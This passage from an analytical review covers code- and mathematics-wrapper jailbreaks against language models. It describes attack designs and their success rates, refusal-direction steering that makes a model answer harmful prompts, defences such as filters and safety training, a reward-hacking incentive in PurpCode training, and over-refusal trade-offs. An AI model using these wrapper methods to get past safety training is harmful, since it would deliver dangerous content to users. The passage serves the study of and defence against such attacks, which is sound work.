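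Their later results show that a 0% success rate for one template proves little. A revised CodeChameleon reached only 2% on GPT-5.6 Luna, and a second attack that disguises requests differently stayed at 0% even after revision, but the two combined reached 66%. The agent developed the combination on the same 50 requests and four models used to test it, so the rate on new requests may well be lower. Still, Luna evidently hadn't learned to resist every attack built on an unfinished program.

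Older cipher attacks show a similar pattern. In *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 scored 97 and 96 out of 100 for robustness to fixed cipher prompts. Against PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its prompt in response to the model's answers, they scored 75 and 20. Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on both tests.

There is less evidence about wrappers on the flagship models of 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested several of them in June and July for FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They built 1,500 prompt designs from 67 components, including code-completion formats. They counted a design as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, they found 63 among the 1,000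 randomly assembled designs and 385 among the 500 an expert chose. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 18 and 231.

The leaderboard gives no separate result for code completion, so we can't tell how much the wrappers contributed to these failures. The tests were also run on the companies' deployed systems, which usually have filters as well as safety training, and a refusal could come from either. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Ma and colleagues' system, which does adapt and could make up to ten queries per request, got harmful answers from GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 requests in a broader test set. The two results are compatible because finding a different prompt for each request is easier than finding one design that works on most of them.

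### What wording against refusals adds to the code

CodeChameleon includes rules that discourage the model from refusing, while CodeAttack's published example has none, which might explain why the newer models resisted one and not the other. Liang and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they did vary the text that accompanies the unfinished program in their own attack, using GPT-4o and AdvBench requests.

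| Text sent with the program | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 90 |
| Same instructions in different words | 72 |
| Original instructions without the wording against refusals | 32 |
| A bare instruction to complete the code | 40 |
| No accompanying text | 36 |

Removing the wording against refusals reduced the success rate by 58 points. The remaining instructions did no better than the program alone. The differences between the last three rows are well within the margin of error.

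This suggests that competing objectives contribute a good deal. The code format also seems to have its own effect, since GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about a third of the programs without the wording against refusals. That rate is well above Atil and colleagues' baseline for GPT-4o on plain HarmBench requests, although a baseline on the same AdvBench requests would be a better comparison.

The experiment doesn't test a plain request that includes the wording against refusals, so we can't tell whether that wording works equally well on ordinary requests or mainly in combination with code. The 90% matches GPT-4o's rate in the main experiment, where the attack had five attempts, so the other versions probably had five attempts too. Their single-attempt rates could be considerably lower.

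The results for the older wrappers on GPT-4o are consistent with this explanation. CodeAttack reached 36%, the same as CodeMimicry's programs without accompanying text, and CodeChameleon reached 94%, close to the full version of CodeMimicry. The match may be a coincidence, because the wrappers differ in many other ways. But if the wording explains the results, GPT-5 Chat may have learned to refuse harmful programs in general but still comply when the prompt also includes an instruction not to refuse.

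### Measuring refusal inside Llama 3

To investigate what happens inside a model when a wrapper works, which success rates can't show, Liang and colleagues ran their attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model. They collected three groups of 50 code prompts: harmful ones that the model answered, harmful ones that it refused, and benign ones that DeepSeek-R1 had written from harmless instructions.

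A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to answer. In the earlier layers, the activations for the three groups of prompts overlapped. From layer 16, about halfway through the model, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the answered prompts stayed mixed with the benign ones.

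To put a number on the separation, they calculated a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing. Let *m*(refused) be the average activation of the refused prompts at some layer and *m*(benign) the average for the benign prompts. The direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

*r* = (*m*(refused) − *m*(benign)) / ‖*m*(refused) − *m*(benign)‖.

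Each group's score is the projection of its average onto this direction:

score(group) = *m*(group) · *r*.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The benign average is (0, 0) and the refused average is (3, 4), so the difference has length 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the benign average scores 0 and the refused average scores 5. The answered prompts average (1, 0), which scores 0.6, close to the benign average.

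In Llama 3 8B, the refused prompts had positive scores that grew in later layers, and the benign prompts had negative scores. The answered prompts scored close to the benign ones in every layer. Liang and colleagues conclude that successful prompts avoid activating the model's refusal direction.

### Why the projection result is partly built in

Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. Subtracting one score from the other gives

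score(refused) − score(benign) = ‖*m*(refused) − *m*(benign)‖,

which is a length and can't be negative. The refused group must therefore score higher than the benign group unless their averages are identical. If someone divided 100 similar prompts into two groups at random and calculated a direction in the same way, the first group would still score higher. The gap in Llama 3 may be much larger than a random split would produce, but its existence isn't a discovery.

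The arithmetic doesn't determine the score of the answered prompts, so their closeness to the benign group is more informative. But the researchers sorted the harmful prompts by whether the model refused them, then looked at the activations that produce the first word of its answer. Those activations should differ between prompts the model is about to answer and prompts it is about to refuse, whatever the reason for the refusal.

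A better direction would come from a separate set of prompts. Other studies have measured jailbreaks against directions obtained more independently. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) took a refusal direction from earlier research and found that jailbreak prompts made the model's activations less similar to it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to use several refusal directions and found that jailbreaks reduced the activations' similarity to five of them by 10% to 58%. These results make it more plausible that CodeMimicry also suppresses refusal, though neither is specific to code wrappers.

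The projection also can't show whether the model recognised the harm, because Liang and colleagues measured only the last token. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there mainly reflect refusal. Liang and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 failed to distinguish the malicious intent of the answered prompts from benign code, but it might have represented the program as harmful at an earlier token and answered anyway.

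### Steering the model towards and away from refusal

The second experiment, called activation steering, changed the activations and recorded what the model did. Liang and colleagues calculated another direction, *v*, this time from the difference between the refused and answered prompts. While the model was running, they added a multiple of it to the activation *h* at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

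The number *α* sets the strength of the push. The paper describes *v* as pointing from refused prompts towards answered ones, but its formula and results fit the opposite direction.

As *α* increased, the model refused more of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. Steering had nearly the opposite effect on the prompts the model had refused, leading it to complete some of those programs with harmful content. Both effects were strongest near layer 16, where the groups had begun to separate.

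This is stronger evidence than the projection because there is always some direction between the averages of two groups of prompts, but steering along it needn't change whether the model refuses. The direction could have reflected the length of the programs, for example, and steering might then have had no effect on refusals. The activations that Liang and colleagues identified evidently influence whether the model refuses.

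The increase in refusals is easier to interpret than the decrease, because disrupting a model is much less likely to produce a refusal than to prevent one. A large push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and garbled output would lower the refusal count. The researchers checked for this by reading the outputs, and they found harmful completions. A push of the same size in a random direction would still be a useful comparison in both cases.

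A clear steering effect doesn't prove that the wrapper works by suppressing this direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier experiments on 13 open chat models in which adding a refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Steering can therefore produce refusals for prompts that involve no jailbreak. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses its own steering experiments to test whether a direction is relevant, not to establish that it causes refusals.

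Liang and colleagues repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 70B with 50 answered prompts, 27 refused ones and the same 50 benign ones. The answered prompts again scored close to the benign group. Steering worked best near layer 40, also about halfway through the model. The pattern therefore isn't limited to one small model, but both models come from Meta. Researchers can't run the same test on GPT-5 Chat or Claude Sonnet 4 because their activations aren't public.

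### Is safety training falling behind coding skill?

Liang and colleagues explain their results with a hypothesis they call "safety generalization lag", in which models keep getting better at code while their safety training, which uses mostly natural language, fails to carry over to it. This combines the claim that safety training currently works less well on code, a case of mismatched generalization, with the claim that the problem persists or grows as coding ability improves.

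The results for Claude Sonnet 4 support the first claim well. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, two automated attacks that rewrite requests in ordinary language, never succeeded against it on either test set. CodeMimicry, with the same helper model and the same limit of five attempts, succeeded on 90% of AdvBench requests and 74% of HarmBench requests. The wording against refusals may account for part of that difference.

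Some models, though, were about as vulnerable to other attacks as to code completion, so the gaps in their safety training extended well beyond unfinished programs. On Llama 3.3 70B, PAIR succeeded on 90% of AdvBench requests, nearly as many as CodeMimicry's 98%. On GPT-5 Chat, FlipAttack, which reverses the text of a request, matched CodeMimicry's 96%.

The second claim has much weaker support. Liang and colleagues didn't measure coding ability, and CodeMimicry had the same 90% success rate on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, as on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. CodeAttack and CodeChameleon were both less effective on Claude Sonnet 4 than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although under the hypothesis their success rates should have stayed about the same or risen. CodeChameleon's higher HarmBench rate on GPT-5 Chat than on GPT-4o fits the idea of a growing lag, but its AdvBench rate didn't change,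 and it got no harmful answers from the later GPT-5.6 Luna.

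## Defences: filters, recovered intent and safety training on code

A developer can screen a prompt before it reaches the model, check the answer before the user sees it, or train the model to refuse wrapped requests. Most tests of these defences on code wrappers come from papers about attacks. Those papers usually report the share of attacks a defence stopped, but not how many ordinary programming requests it would also have stopped, so even the best results call for some caution.

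### Altering or screening the prompt

Some early defences target attacks that add a string of near-gibberish to a plain request. Attackers find the string by computer search, and changing a few characters often stops it from working. One defence has a language model paraphrase the prompt, which removes the string. Another, SmoothLLM, inserts, swaps or overwrites random characters, sends the altered prompt to the model and searches the answer for phrases that suggest a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal".

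Ren and colleagues tried both defences on CodeAttack, with the request stored in a stack. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 86 | 84 | 86 | 86 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Random insertions | 82 | 34 | 84 | 86 | 82 |
| Random swaps | 82 | 52 | 84 | 86 | 86 |
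| Random overwriting | 82 | 40 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

A coherent program still works as a prompt after these changes because it doesn't depend on an exact string of characters. If a random swap turns "bread" into "braed" in the bread function, the model can still infer the word from its spelling, the function's name and the other words in the list. Paraphrasing interferes even less, since a good paraphrase preserves the request.

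The large reductions on GPT-4 seem to have come from the search for phrases. Ren and colleagues noticed that this model tended to include words from the list in its harmful answers, which made those answers easier to detect. A filter like this would also block harmless answers that mention something being illegal.

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a prompt of *N* tokens,

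perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *P*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores much higher than a program written by a helper model, which follows familiar syntax and uses sensible names. Liang and colleagues tested such a filter against their attack, CodeMimicry, allowing up to five attempts per request. The attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on eight models. The researchers set the threshold at the average perplexity of plain AdvBench requests, so the filter would have blocked some ordinary English sentences while letting nearly all the programs through.

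Removing comments, which nearly stopped CodeAttack, worked better. Liang and colleagues' filter used text-matching rules to delete comments before the prompt reached the model. It cut CodeMimicry's success rate from 90–98% to 20–26% on three models. CodeChameleon's rate fell from 94% to 34% on GPT-4o, but only from 80% to 58% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 48% to 40% on Llama 3.1 70B. CodeChameleon probably depends less on comments because it supplies its own decoding function.

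Programmers use comments to tell a coding assistant what a function should do, so deleting them could make the assistant much less useful. Liang and colleagues didn't measure this effect. The filter might suit a service that rarely receives code, but it would be a poor default for a programming tool.

### Working out what the prompt asks for

A developer can have another language model check the prompt for a harmful purpose rather than for suspicious text. Liang and colleagues tested one such defence, SelfDefend, with GPT-4o as the detector. CodeMimicry's success rate fell from 90–100% to 4–14% across the eight target models.

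GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 90% of the requests without a detector and to 12% when it also acted as the detector. It could evidently recognise most of these programs as harmful when its task was to look for harm, even though it usually completed them, so the wrapper probably doesn't work mainly by hiding the request's meaning.

Liang and colleagues report low attack success rates for SelfDefend, but not how many harmless programs it flagged. A detector that flagged every unfinished program would have stopped all the attacks, so we can't tell from those rates whether a programming company could use SelfDefend.

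Zhang and colleagues propose a related defence for mathematical wrappers, which they call inverse semantic mapping. The attacker applies an encoding *E* to a request *x* and sends *E*(*x*). A moderator model between the user and the target would apply a learned decoder *D*, chosen so that

*D*(*E*(*x*)) ≈ *x*.

A standard safety classifier would then check the recovered request. For the set theory problem about kitchen actions, the moderator might write "The user wants the steps for baking bread", and the classifier would let the problem through.

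This separates reading the mathematics from judging the request, so the classifier would only have to handle plain language. But both stages have to work:

P(blocked) = P(intent recovered) × P(flagged, given recovery).

If the moderator recovered 90% of harmful requests and the classifier flagged 80% of those, the defence would block 72%, ignoring any that the classifier flagged by chance. These numbers are hypothetical because nobody has tested the proposal. Zhang and colleagues describe it as conceptual and say its feasibility, computing requirements and performance against attackers who adapt to it are unknown.

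Each prompt the system checks would require an extra model call. Either the target would have to wait for the result, or the system would have to hold back the target's answer until the check finished. A small moderator would use less compute, but it might fail to decode a problem that a more capable target can decode. Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect applies here.

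The moderator could also make harmless mathematics look dangerous. For example, it might turn an exercise about how a disease spreads through a population into a request for help spreading one. A test would therefore need harmless problems on sensitive topics as well as wrapped attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest flagging prompts with an unusually high density of mathematical symbols. Their own results make this unpromising, since adding symbols to a request barely raised the average attack success rate. Such symbols also appear in most legitimate mathematics, so they are a poor sign of an attack. The paper mentions dedicated classifiers for mathematical content and systems in which several models compare their interpretations of a prompt, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test either.

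### Checking the answer

An output filter avoids some of the difficulty of reading the wrapper, because an attacker needs a usable answer. Even if the mathematics in the bread problem is obscure, a useful real-world example has to mention flour, water and baking. The filter can check that example without solving the problem. It can also ignore attempts that failed, such as a proof that names no real actions.

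Filters that check the model's answer performed poorly in early tests. When Ren and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the answers to CodeAttack, the attack's success rate fell by 8 percentage points on Code Llama 70B and by no more than 2 on the other four models. Liang and colleagues gave Llama Guard both the prompt and the answer, but CodeMimicry's success rate was still 76% to 92%, and it stayed at 90% on Claude Sonnet 4.

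These filters may have performed poorly because the harmful text was inside a program. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-3.5 to assess its own outputs. It flagged them far more often after a script had extracted the text from the code. An output filter could also extract the text before checking it, but it would still have to judge a harmful program as code.

The judges in these experiments are indirect evidence that stronger output filters are possible. When GPT-4 decides whether a CodeAttack answer is harmful, it does much the same job as a filter, and its decisions usually agreed with those of human evaluators. But a judge has some advantages over a deployed filter. In CodeMimicry, for example, it receives the original request in plain language.

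Output filters also have limits that a better classifier may not remove. A user can ask for the answer in an encoded form, and the 2023 Base64 attacks worked mainly when the answer was encoded too. A coding agent may spread its work over several files, none of which looks harmful alone. A filter that checks complete answers also has to wait until the model finishes writing, which is awkward for a completion tool that must respond almost immediately.

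### Training the model to refuse wrapped requests

The most direct form of training is to teach the model to refuse wrapped requests. Liang and colleagues took 50 AdvBench requests and generated ten CodeMimicry prompts from each. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these 500 examples and 100 harmless code samples, then tested it on 50 other requests. The attack success rate fell from 90% to 62%.

Adding training examples in code helped, as the mismatched generalization account predicts, but most attacks still succeeded. The training set was small, covering only 50 distinct harmful requests, and the test was fairly demanding because the attack could revise its program after a failure. The experiment can't show whether more varied examples would stop the remaining attacks or whether the instruction to complete the code would still override the refusal.

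Other methods train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to consider safety in those steps. SafeChain trains a model on safe reasoning, while SAFEPATH concentrates on the start of the reasoning. Liang and colleagues tested both on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the success rates, as percentages, of CodeMimicry and two attacks that use ordinary language, AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR.

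| Attack | No added training | SafeChain | SAFEPATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMimicry | 92 | 94 | 42 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| PAIR | 82 | 64 | 8 |

SAFEPATH stopped almost all the ordinary-language attacks, but CodeMimicry still succeeded 42% of the time. This suggests the training carried over only partly to code, though CodeMimicry's wording, which discourages refusals, may also have helped it succeed.

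Circuit breakers and a similar method, Representation Bending, train the model's internal activations instead of only its output. Circuit breakers aim to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful output, whatever prompt produced them. A defence that acts this late might need fewer training examples of each wrapper.

Circuit breakers reduced CodeMimicry's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 90% to 8%, and Representation Bending reduced it to 38%. After either kind of training, the activations for previously successful prompts moved closer to those for refused prompts. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' earlier finding that steering activations in that direction made the model refuse more often.

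The 8% result is the best they report for training, but it comes from one small model and one attack. They don't report the effect on ordinary programming or how often the model refused harmless requests. Those checks matter because the successful attack prompts originally had activations close to those of harmless code, so training that moves the attack prompts towards refusal might also move some harmless code.

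### When the model can answer only in code

Developers sometimes restrict a model's output to valid code so that other software can run it. The model then cannot refuse in an English sentence, even if it normally would. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, from June 2026, introduces CodeShield, a defence for this situation.

CodeShield teaches a model to refuse in words when it can, and otherwise to write unrelated, harmless code, which the researchers call honeypot code. If baking bread were a disallowed topic, for example, the model might respond with a function that sorts a list of dates. The researchers wanted honeypot code to vary because a model that always gave the same empty response would no longer be safe once someone ruled out that response.

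The training uses direct preference optimisation, which compares two answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, the quantity it minimises is

loss = −ln σ(*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)), where *s*(*y*) = *β* ln(*P*new(*y*) / *P*old(*y*)).

*P*old and *P*new are the probabilities the model gives an answer before and after training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the scale. At the start of training, the two scores are equal and the loss is about 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

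For each of 2,000 malicious coding requests, the researchers built preference pairs that ranked a refusal above harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. They used five harmless samples per request, which gave 20,000 pairs, and added 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's programming ability.

The researchers tested CodeShield with 502 malicious coding requests from two test sets, and compared it with training that only taught the model to prefer refusals over harmful code. The table shows, as percentages, the average attack success rate across the test sets and the average share of ordinary programming problems the model solved on its first attempt.

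| Model and measure | Original | Refusal training only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ASR with words allowed | 28.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ASR with code only | 83.1 | 77.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, problems solved | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ASR with words allowed | 71.9 | 34.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ASR with code only | 84.3 | 45.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, problems solved | 49.3 | 44.9 | 51.5 |
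| Llama 3 8B, ASR with words allowed | 54.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASR with code only | 66.7 | 46.6 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, problems solved | 53.7 | 45.2 | 46.9 |

The gap was clearest in Qwen2.5-Coder. Refusal training made the model much safer when it could answer in words but hardly changed its behaviour when it couldn't. A model can therefore learn to refuse a request without learning another safe way to respond. Examples of safe code closed most of the gap in all three models.

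The defence also held up fairly well against an attacker that could change the output restrictions over ten rounds. The attack succeeded between 4% and 13% of the time on the individual test sets. The paper describes this as little increase, though on Qwen2.5 7B the rate rose from 3.3% to 8.6% on one set and from 7.9% to 12.6% on the other. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on 87 of 100 answers, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

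The loss in programming ability varied by model. Llama 3 8B solved 6.8 percentage points fewer problems after CodeShield training, a drop the researchers consider acceptable. Refusal training alone lowered its score slightly more, so the harmless code examples probably weren't the cause.

These programming problems don't test whether the model mistakes a legitimate security request for a malicious one. Under CodeShield, that mistake could be harder to notice than an ordinary refusal, because a programmer whose software accepts only code might receive a valid but unrelated function with no explanation.

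The malicious requests were also in plain language, with no wrapper, so the study doesn't show that CodeShield would stop CodeAttack or CodeMimicry. It helps explain code wrappers mainly by providing evidence that refusals learned as sentences may not carry over to answers written as code.

### Teaching a coding model security rules

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding model to reason about security before it answers. The method adapts deliberative alignment, an OpenAI approach that teaches a model written safety rules and then uses reinforcement learning to train it to apply them.

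During the rule-learning stage, the model trains on examples in which the response examines the user's intent, identifies the relevant security rules and then gives an answer. Automatic checks remove examples with bad answers. The model then trains on a larger set of tasks, with rewards for avoiding insecure code, refusing to help with cyberattacks, solving programming problems correctly and answering harmless security questions.

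If a reward depends only on whether the answer contains insecure code, the model can earn it by writing no code. Liu and colleagues observed this problem and changed the reward for secure-coding tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. On these tasks alone, a model would still earn more reward on average by refusing whenever its chance of writing secure code was below 80%. The harmless questions and ordinary programming problems help to offset this incentive.

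The resulting model, PurpCode-32B, responded safely to 98.2% of 1,000 malicious conversations that university teams in an Amazon-run competition had designed to defeat a smaller version of PurpCode. It also resisted 88% to 100% of attempts with several established jailbreaks, with its lowest rate on an attack that unfolds over several turns. However, none of the named jailbreaks was a code-completion or mathematical wrapper.

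The training may have added little to some of these refusal rates. In a controlled comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses to the competition conversations was 96.1% before training and 96.8% afterwards. On another test of help with cyberattacks, the share fell from 99.1% to 96.2%. The model improved more at writing secure code for ordinary requests, which is a different problem from refusing malicious ones.

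### How often defences refuse legitimate requests

PurpCode's evaluation measures false refusals directly. CyberSecEval includes 750 harmless requests that resemble requests for help with cyberattacks. Liu and colleagues wrote XSCode, a set of 589 harmless coding requests containing security-related words, and counted an answer as successful only if the model helped and its code was secure. The table gives the percentage of requests each model handled successfully on these two sets and on XSTest, which is not about programming.

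| Model | CyberSecEval | XSCode | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode-32B | 92.7 | 93.5 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.1 | 84.7 | 97.6 |
| o4-mini | 92.5 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.2 | 86.9 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.5 | 87.6 | 94.4 |

PurpCode-32B therefore failed to answer about 7% of the CyberSecEval requests properly, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Its lead on XSCode may reflect more secure code as well as fewer refusals, because the score combines both.

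The controlled comparison shows that a safety score can be misleading on its own. SafeCoder, an earlier training method, and PurpCode scored 97.9% and 98.4% on one test of secure coding. But the SafeCoder model answered only 26.3% of the harmless CyberSecEval requests, while the PurpCode model answered 97.9%. SafeCoder also reduced the share of problems solved on a standard programming test from 79.9% to 48.8%, while PurpCode raised it to 82.4%.

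Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are malicious and that a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 90 malicious requests and 999 harmless ones. A company might accept that many false alarms from a filter for requests about biological weapons, but not from one applied to every prompt that contains an unfinished function.

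Claude Sonnet 4's results suggest that a model can resist wrappers without refusing everything suspicious. It had the highest score in the table on harmless CyberSecEval requests and was among the models most resistant to wrappers in Liang and colleagues' tests. But the harmless requests were in ordinary language, so the score doesn't measure how often the model refuses a legitimate request inside a program or a mathematics problem. A direct test would put harmful and harmless requests into the same wrappers and measure how often the model answers the harmful ones and refuses the harmless ones.
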